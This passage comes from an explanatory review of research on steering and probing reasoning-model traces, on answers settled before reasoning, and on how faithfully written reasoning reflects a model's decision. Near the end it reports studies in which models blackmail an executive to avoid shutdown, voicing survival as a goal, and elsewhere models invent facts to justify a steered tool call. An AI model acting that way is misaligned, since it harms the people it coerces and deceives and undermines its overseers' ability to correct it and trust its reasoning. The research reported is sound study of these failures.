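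"To" therefore helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harmed the reasoning models, probably because it starts a conventional worked solution. This would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which doesn't always produce one, but it would replace the several thousand tokens of checking that the reasoning models would otherwise have written.

Not every reasoning vector works this way. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector one layer earlier gave a larger accuracy gain. It acted mostly through the part of the final layer that processes each token separately, and also affected later words, for example by favouring "calculations" over "solution". Vectors at other layers improved accuracy too, but they changed the model's final activations in a very different direction from the last-layer vector. Researchers who claim to steer reasoning should still include a condition that supplies the favoured opening word without steering.

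### Confidence and when to stop

A model's confidence affects how long it keeps checking an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* examined three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times before stopping.

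To build a confidence vector, the researchers interrupted the trace after each proposal, asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compared the activations behind high and low ratings. Adding the vector raised the model's stated confidence. It also made the model less likely to follow a proposal with a word such as "Wait", even though the researchers hadn't built the vector from examples of backtracking.

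They built a second vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the first but had little effect on stated confidence, and the two vectors were almost at right angles. A model can evidently stop because something like its confidence has changed, or because it has been pushed more directly towards the words that end a trace. Two vectors with the same effect on length may therefore be changing different things in the model.

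When the researchers started steering at a proposal partway through a trace, adding confidence reduced the remaining reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens and 4.18 proposals, while subtracting confidence increased it by 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy barely changed at the steering strengths they selected, which makes sense if the model had usually settled on its answer and was only rechecking it.

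Added confidence does harm when the proposed answer is wrong. In cases where Olmo 3 32B had shown that it could find the right answer, it recovered from a wrong proposal 16% of the time without steering (42 of 260 attempts), 11% with added confidence (28 of 260) and 18% with reduced confidence (48 of 260). The differences were smaller in the other two models.

The researchers also tried steering from the start of the response and steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens. The table shows the average change across five benchmarks, compared with no steering.

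| Model | From the start: accuracy, length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points, −15.2% | −0.7 points, −7.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.4 points, −8.4% | +0.4 points, −3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.2 points, −20.0% | −0.7 points, −10.4% |

Delaying the steering recovered some or all of the lost accuracy but lost about half or more of the reduction in length. The researchers suggest that early overconfidence makes the model skip checks on steps that everything later depends on. Olmo's results on the 2026 AIME fit this, with accuracy of 80.8% without steering, 75.8% with steering from the start and 79.2% with the delay. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did not follow the pattern, as its accuracy on the same exam fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with the delay. The exam has only 30 problems, so neither model's result is conclusive.

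The delay also reduces the total amount of steering. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steered responses averaged only 1,100 to 1,500 tokens, so most would have finished before delayed steering began. Accuracy might have recovered because the steering came later or because there was less of it. Comparing early and late steering over the same number of tokens would separate the two explanations.

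### Whether the reasoning gets better

If a model's activations show whether its reasoning is on the right track, it seems natural to use them to steer the model toward correct reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a puzzle in which a player combines numbers from a set of six to reach a target. For example, a player can make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. A wrong step can make the target unreachable. Software can check for this after every step, so the researchers knew exactly when the reasoning had gone wrong.

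Researchers trained a small model of 3 million parameters to write out its search and backtrack from dead ends. Probes on its activations could predict whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of a trace, a probe ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one about 94% of the time.

Steering with these directions didn't help, even though one of them was trained specifically to make correct answers more likely. Among the settings tested for steering attention heads, the most successful corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, mainly for the worse.

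A likely reason is that the vector is the same for every puzzle, while the correct next step is different each time. A fixed vector can make a general habit more likely, such as backtracking, but it can't specify a particular step, such as multiplying 10 by 50. The activations a probe reads may also reflect how well the search is going without helping to direct it. Nwadike and colleagues tested one very small model trained only on this puzzle, so steering might work better on a larger model with more habits to adjust.

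Steering improves accuracy in some larger models. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different vectors for different stages of a solution and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. Steering corrected 38.7% of the wrong answers and made 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Steering an early stage was often more effective than steering a late one, even though the later activations better predicted whether the answer would be right.

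*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also raised accuracy by strengthening a feature that made the model challenge its earlier approach as if in conversation. The paper estimates that part of the gain came from greater use of problem-solving strategies. Not all such features help. In a small test on Gemma-3-12B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) strengthened three features that had looked like signs of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME problems stayed at 26.7% with one and fell to 20% and 10% with the others. All three reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

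Even a real gain in accuracy may come from a change in when the model stops. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on logic problems. On average, traces that had originally led to wrong answers became almost ten steps shorter, while those that had led to right answers became about two steps longer. In the paper's example, the model got stuck in a loop of self-checking without steering, but stopped early with the correct answer when steered. Steering also made the model use "so" 18.3% more often.

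The hybrids from Venhoff and colleagues are the best evidence that steering can do more than alter style and length. On GSM8K, one of them raised a 32-billion-parameter base model from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%, while steering only about 12% of tokens. Much of the gain depended on which behaviours the hybrids chose. In the two pairs where the researchers tested this, the hybrids normally closed about 77% of the gap to the reasoning model, but only 20–28% when they chose behaviours at random. Steering in random directions made accuracy worse than not steering.

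The hybrids relied on a reasoning model to decide when to steer and with which vector, so the vectors alone did not produce the improvement. Together, these experiments suggest that steering improves reasoning when a model already has the necessary skill but doesn't use it at the right moment. None of them shows a fixed vector giving a model a skill it lacked.

### How closely the answer follows the trace

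Steering might also affect how much a model relies on its reasoning when it writes the answer. In one informal experiment, a researcher trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write irrelevant reasoning but still answer school maths problems correctly. The researcher then built two vectors from the difference between this model and the original, one at the start of the trace and one just after its end. Subtracting the first made the reasoning relevant again, while subtracting the second made the answer worse and more like the irrelevant reasoning before it. The researcher suggested that the second vector controls how closely the answer follows the reasoning.

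This is very weak evidence. It comes from a few days' work on one model with unusual training, and the steered answers were often ungrammatical or repetitive. The vectors had little or no effect on the original model. The result also has a simpler explanation. The training had taught the model to write nonsense and then switch to a proper answer, so subtracting the second vector may just have kept it from switching.

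*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* provides a better test by planting errors in the reasoning. It steers models to use a faulty step they had ignored. It also steers the activations at the faulty step in the opposite direction when the planted error has led the model to a wrong answer. If the correct answer returns, the model has stopped relying on that step. The paper also tests whether a steering direction built on one set of competition problems works on two others. Because the steering acts inside the trace, it tests whether the model uses a particular step, but not whether a vector applied to the answer can make the model follow or ignore its reasoning as a whole.

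## Checking whether the answer was settled before the reasoning

Steering or monitoring a reasoning trace is most useful when the model works out its answer there. But an answer can be pre-committed, meaning the model's activations already encode it before the trace begins. The travel assistant's sum might then only justify a "yes" that was already encoded.

Researchers usually test this by training a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. If the probe succeeds, they steer the model along the direction it found and count how many answers flip. A successful probe shows that the answer was predictable at that point, and flips show that the direction can influence it. The answer may still not have been settled, because a model that leans towards "yes" before reasoning could switch to "no" after calculating an arrival time of 16:35.

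### Predicting yes or no before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues ran both steps on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike reasoning models, these are not specially trained to deliberate before answering. They reasoned in their ordinary output because the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". In the four tasks, the models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

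The researchers recorded the activations at the colon that ends the prompt. Using 500 training questions per task, they took the difference of means, "yes" minus "no", as a direction $w$. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each activation $x$ pointed in that direction:

$$s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The reported AUC is the probability that a question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The order of the two answer options was random, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting "A" or "B".

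| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Average AUC | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social judgement | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out those answers during the reasoning, which leaves less for a probe to find beforehand.

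The pattern has exceptions. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes still did well. On logical deduction, it helped Gemma 2 9B far more than the other models, raising its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet that model also had the best probe score on the task. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

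Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the wrong answer. Steering along the probe direction always flipped more answers than steering along random directions of the same length. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions disrupted them less.

The steered explanations went wrong in two ways. One was what Cox and colleagues call confabulation, in which the conclusion follows from an invented premise. For example, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered no. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes.

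In non-entailment, the other kind of failure, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, in a puzzle about fruit prices, a steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest and then rejected that same statement.

Many flips were less orderly than these examples. GPT-5-mini classified the steered responses, then classified a random sample of 200 again. It had first labeled 47 of those 200 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. It had labeled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. The second classification matched the first 81.5% of the time. Responses with both faults became more common as steering grew stronger, so some flips probably reflect damaged reasoning.

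Cox and colleagues read the invented premises as evidence that the models could still reason, because these false statements were the ones needed to support the steered answer. But the vector may have changed more than the answer. They found that the probe directions favoured words for general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than answer labels. Pushing a model towards "plausible" might therefore change what it recalls about Messi, and it would then reason normally from a fact it had recalled wrongly.

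The non-entailment cases suggest that steering can change an answer without first changing the argument for it. They don't show that the model reached its conclusion because it had settled on an answer before reasoning, since the steering vector was still acting when the model wrote that conclusion.

Cox and colleagues got different results with the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its probe scores were much lower than the other models' on every task except anachronisms, where they exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped few of its answers on any task, including anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text of their trace and less on an early answer.

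The steering method may also have been a poor fit for this model. GPT-OSS 20B has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. *Therefore I am. I Think* left the same model out of its steering experiments on the grounds that the architecture needed a different technique.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* ran the test on two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It predicted whether the model would call a tool, such as a weather service, rather than whether it would answer yes or no. The questions came from When2Call and BFCL, two benchmarks that include requests the available tools can't fulfil.

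Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped about 5% of the way through the trace and rose back to almost 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

The dip could mean the model became less certain as it began to reason. It could also come from the method, which reads one token at a time. A token partway through a trace might be part of a tool description and carry little information about the decision.

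The researchers built a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning and applied it to 100 questions in each direction. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B changed its decision.

| Benchmark and direction | Thinking on, strength 4 | Thinking on, strength 8 | Thinking on, strength 12 | Thinking off, strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a call | 10% | 26% | 49% | 18% |
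| When2Call, towards a call | 16% | 38% | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from a call | 6% | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards a call | 11% | 32% | 53% | 27% |

GLM-Z1-9B was harder to steer on When2Call, where the highest strength flipped 11% of decisions away from a call and 21% towards one. On BFCL, the highest strength flipped 58% and 79% respectively, but the researchers used larger values there because the activations were larger. Their control, an unrelated true/false vector, flipped no decisions, so the effect was not a response to just any steering vector.

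In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it again wrote that the request was about music, not volume, but then wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified how steering changed each response. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it noticed a problem, as with the song, and dismissed it.

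Steering away from a tool call more often produced hesitation. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one. Under steering, it expressed doubt about whether it needed to know the state, wrote almost three times as much and finally asked for more information. The two judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to see rationalisation.

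### Why thinking made steering easier

At the highest strength, Qwen3-4B flipped more often with thinking on than off in all four tests. The smallest gap, 26% against 20%, could easily be chance with 100 questions, but the others are too large for that. This is some evidence against the idea that the decision is final before the trace begins. If the decision were already final, letting the model think should make little difference to how easily we can change it.

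One explanation is that steering changes the reasoning, and the model then follows what it has written. For example, if the model writes that the user probably wants the volume raised, that remark gives it a reason to call the tool and stays in the text for every later step.

But turning thinking on also gives the vector many more tokens to act on. The traces that flipped towards a call on When2Call averaged 735 tokens under steering. In addition, the vector came from runs with thinking on, so it may fit the model's activations less well with thinking off. Steering the same number of tokens in both modes, with a vector built separately for each, would test these explanations.

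Some decisions were probably less settled than others. Without steering, the models reasoned for longer on questions where steering flipped the decision than on those where it did not. This held for both models, both benchmarks and both directions. For example, when Qwen3-4B was steered away from a call on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 537 tokens for decisions that flipped and 208 for those that did not. The models may have been less certain about the questions with longer traces, though longer traces also received more steering.

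### Reasoning theater

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole trace in two reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

The researchers tried to predict the final answer at each point in a trace in three ways. They used a probe on the activations so far, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text. Probes that used a single token's activations were right 32% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The main probe combined activations from all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones, and was right 88% of the time.

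The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved along the trace. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), so some of its reasoning on hard questions may have been performative too.

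Difficulty also depends on the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the larger models' answers were generally more predictable at the start of an MMLU-Redux trace. A large model may remember a fact that a small one has to work out.

The gap between the probe and the monitor partly reflects the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to answer "N/A" rather than guess early, and to ignore options the model had only mentioned. A monitor allowed to guess might have identified some answers sooner.

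Expressions of doubt partly reflected real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared about half as often when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 otherwise). But their timing didn't reliably match changes in the probe's prediction, so a "Wait" at one step is weak evidence that the model's answer was changing there.

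Much of the later reasoning was unnecessary for accuracy. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. The summary also says that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Training rewards correct answers, so it does little to make the model state one as soon as it is available.

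Other work suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer. They excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the remaining traces, the model's confidence in its final answer jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle. The timing depended more on the model family than on the task. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43–68%.

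Scalena and colleagues say the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer. Their own test, which altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics, suggests that this is slightly too strong. Altering half the numbers in the text up to the jump changed the answer 73% of the time, and altering half the numbers after it still changed the answer 28% of the time.

Mismatches between text and activations also appear in a wider range of models. For nine models on seven benchmarks, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared when an answer became settled in the activations with when it appeared in the text. The two matched on an average of 61.9% of steps.

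### An early answer can still change

An answer can still change after a probe becomes confident in it. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer, so stopping at 90% confidence would have given the wrong one.

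The data from Cox and colleagues contain similar cases. On the sports task, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted the model's answers well (0.956), but replacing the reasoning with "..." changed 52% of answers in a sample of 50, so about half of them depended on the reasoning being there. An effect this large was unusual, since removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

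Misleading reasoning had a larger effect. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, 52–78% of the answers changed when GPT-5 had altered the reasoning to support the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model forms them before reasoning but can still abandon them.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found the same with addition. He tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of its training. On ten problems, the earliest and final versions both answered correctly without reasoning. Dalton then gave both versions complete traces, written by the earliest version, that ended in a wrong answer. The earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final version repeated it seven times.

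Dalton also interrupted correct traces and asked for the sum immediately. The models could often give the sum before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. This drop resembles the dip in the tool-call probes. A model interrupted halfway through an addition may just give the partial result it was working on, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models had lost the answer.

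A model might also override an early answer on its own. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo examined the model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in five of six runs that ended with "drive".

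This could mean that the reasoning overcame an early preference for walking. But it would be strange for that preference to stay dominant until the moment the model recommended driving, so the oracle may have been wrong. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. With the answer already in the text it was reading, the oracle identified "walk" in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question and in 11 when the question named both options.

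Probes inside a trace can also mislead because a model's activations must encode an option just before the model mentions it, whether or not that option will be the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option mentioned and for the final answer. They tested both on an artificial reasoning task, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong option. The probe for the next option was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

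The final answer is sometimes easier to read. On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues found that a probe could read the final answer from Qwen3-8B's activations much better than it could read the next option, even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was reading the model's choice rather than solving the question itself. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and Han and colleagues could not establish which difference mattered.

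This problem is less serious at the last token before the reasoning, because a trace rarely opens by naming an option. The main worry there is that the probe detects something in the question that makes one answer likely. In the iPhone example, it might detect that an object is out of place, which would usually be enough to predict the answer even if the model still needed its reasoning to reach that answer.

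Predictions made before the reasoning can still be useful. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes at this point to predict whether a model would rationalise an answer hinted at in the prompt. Such a warning could be valuable even if the model sometimes rejected the hinted answer after reasoning.

### Steering only the last token before the reasoning

Neither steering study shows which part of the response caused the flips, because both steered the reasoning and the answer together. *Therefore I am. I Think* also steered the prompt. So a flip could come from changing an early answer, changing the reasoning or steering the final words directly. The five-condition test can separate the reasoning from the answer, but neither span includes the point where a pre-committed answer is supposed to exist.

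A more direct test would steer only the last token before the reasoning and then let the model write normally. If the vector changed a pre-committed answer, the effect would have to reach the answer through that token's stored activations or the text that followed. Activation patching, which would replace the activations at that token with those from a run that gave the opposite answer, would test the same idea without a steering vector.

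The single-token test would need its own steering strength, because a strength chosen for the whole response might be far too weak for one token. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used maximum strengths of 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token, but 3 for both when steering every token.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* steered the model toward confidence at only the last token of a sentence in which it proposed an answer. This was a more reliable way to change how often the model backtracked than rewriting the sentence to sound more or less confident.

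To test how firmly a model holds an early answer, we also need questions where correct reasoning should change it. We could collect train questions where the probe predicts "yes" but the journey ends after 16:30, and count how often the model finishes with "no". If it usually does, the early "yes" was only a first guess. If it calculates an arrival time of 16:35 and still answers "yes", the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

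## Editing the written reasoning instead of the activations

Researchers can also edit the written trace to test how much the answer depends on the reasoning. This needs no steering vector, and it works on any model that will continue from a partly written trace. As in the re-read condition, the edit can affect the answer only through the text.

### How a text edit works

Suppose the assistant is choosing between the 13:40 and the 14:40, and its trace includes the sentence "Fifteen minutes is a thin margin." To test whether that sentence affects the recommendation, we cut the trace just after it and let the model finish 100 times. We then replace the sentence and let the model finish another 100 times. If the model recommends the 13:40 in 70 runs with the original sentence and 50 with the replacement, the original raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of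 about 13 points.

The unedited runs are necessary because a model that samples its words can change its answer without any edit. A study that compares one edited run with the original answer will count some of this variation as an effect of the edit.

The replacement can be an error, a paraphrase, filler or nothing. Researchers can also truncate the trace and ask for the answer immediately. For the other edits, we have to decide whether to keep the text that followed or have the model write it again. If we keep it, it may repeat the idea we removed, for example by mentioning "only 15 minutes to spare". If the model writes it again, it may restate the idea in different words. Either way, the edit can appear to have no effect even though the model relied on the idea.

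### Lanham and colleagues' tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried several of these edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant predates reasoning models, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences.

They truncated the reasoning after each sentence and measured how often the answer matched the one the model gave with its full reasoning. If $m(f)$ is the match rate when the model sees a fraction $f$ of the reasoning, their summary score is the area over the curve:

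$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

A score of 0 means that truncation never changed the answer. Scores ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra, where the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. Reasoning can evidently change a model's answers without making them better. A set of logic questions had the second-highest score, 0.26, but reasoning improved accuracy there by only one point.

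In another test, a language model wrote an error into one sentence of the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant continued from there. In a question about television ownership, the error changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Adding errors to the reasoning produced higher scores than truncating it on all eight sets. After truncation, the model can still give the answer it would have given anyway, whereas an error pushes it towards a different one. But the model also rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each error, so sampling variation may explain part of the gap.

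Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and that dots in place of reasoning gave no benefit. Among newer models, however, dots helped the larger ones that Brauer and colleagues tested in 2026, and paraphrasing harms the performance of many reasoning models.

### Why a single edit can mislead

Reasoning models often recover from edits to their written reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested seven kinds of edit on nine models, at five points in each trace. The edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. After most edits, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of eight continuations. The test used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery was probably easier than it would be on problems at the limit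 of a model's ability.

The models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences, but this share rose for roughly five sentences after most edits. QwQ-32B's traces became 16% longer after a wrong step and 167% longer after the Wikipedia paragraph. A study that recorded only final answers would have missed these effects.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the meaning. It removed most expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Traces also became 22–62% shorter in seven of the nine models. A rewritten sentence can therefore change an answer through its style, so an experiment on content should use replacements that match the original's style.

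A null result is also weak evidence when several steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps or replaced them with filler and left the rest of the trace in place. Even when an edited step was important, the models could still recover the correct answer from the remaining steps.

### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

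In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to remove an idea from the whole trace. They adapted a published scenario in which a model with access to company emails learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models in this position sometimes threaten to expose the affair.

The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence and sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then calculated the importance of each sentence $S_i$:

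$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the trace contains the sentence $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from $S_i$. The researchers judged this by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

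By this measure, every kind of sentence was about equally important. Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were restoring the removed ideas, so they also measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of times its idea reappears before a resample omits it. After resampling from a sentence, they searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from that point.

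They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, now scored as more important. This is partly built into the measure, since a trace that never mentions a threat is unlikely to end in one. The low scores are more informative, because they show that the outcome changed little even when an idea was completely absent.

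### Reading motives from a trace

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," scored lowest. The models abandoned these after about one to four resamplings, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the outcome by only 0.001–0.003 on the divergence scale. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting them also had almost no effect.

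The experiment shows that the model would have been about as likely to blackmail Kyle if it had never written that it wanted to survive, even though a reader of one of these traces would naturally take survival as its motive. Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are closer to rationalisations than causes.

Self-preservation may still have played a part. The emails still described the shutdown after the researchers removed the sentence, and the prompt told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. The model could have responded to the threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues accept that their method can't rule this out, because it examines only text. Testing the motive would require changing the situation, for example by adding an email that cancels the shutdown, and counting how often the model still resorts to blackmail.

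A sentence can nearly always accompany an outcome yet have little effect on it. When Macar and colleagues studied a model that screened job applicants, 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### On-policy and off-policy edits

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a replacement sentence has more influence when the model itself generates it from the preceding text (an on-policy edit) than when it comes from elsewhere (an off-policy edit). To make on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern. The off-policy edits were sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts.

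They inserted the sentences into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Off-policy sentences mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing almost unchanged. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether they inserted the sentences at the most important points in a trace or at random ones.

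The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. The last column comes from the same test on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / acknowledged / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / acknowledged / changed plan | Maths: ignored / acknowledged / changed plan |
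|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% / 10.7% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 7.5% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 26.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 9.7% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 3.8% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 25.9% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 10.3% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 4.5% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 28.9% / 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% / 21.1% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 5.5% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 12.6% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as other inserted sentences. But they changed their plans almost as often after a hand-written sentence (64.7%) as after an on-policy one (67.4%), so these local reactions can't explain most of the difference in outcomes. Some changes may have been temporary, and others went in an unhelpful direction. In one trace, the model was thinking about Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?"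 It then switched to reporting his behaviour to colleagues so that the company would remove him.

The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. "However, that's speculative" was a direct response to a far-fetched idea the model had just written, while the hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent choose sentences that the model was likely to write. These still had less effect than on-policy ones, so high probability alone isn't enough to produce the same effect.

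On-policy editing is also limited to testing ideas that the model already has some tendency to express at a given point in the trace. If the model never produces an ethical objection there, for example, researchers have none to insert.

On maths problems, the models ignored on-policy sentences more often than any others, and changed course most often after hand-written ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. "Check the subtraction" is useful in almost any solution, whereas a doubt about blackmail has to address the specific plan.

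### When inserted text does change the answer

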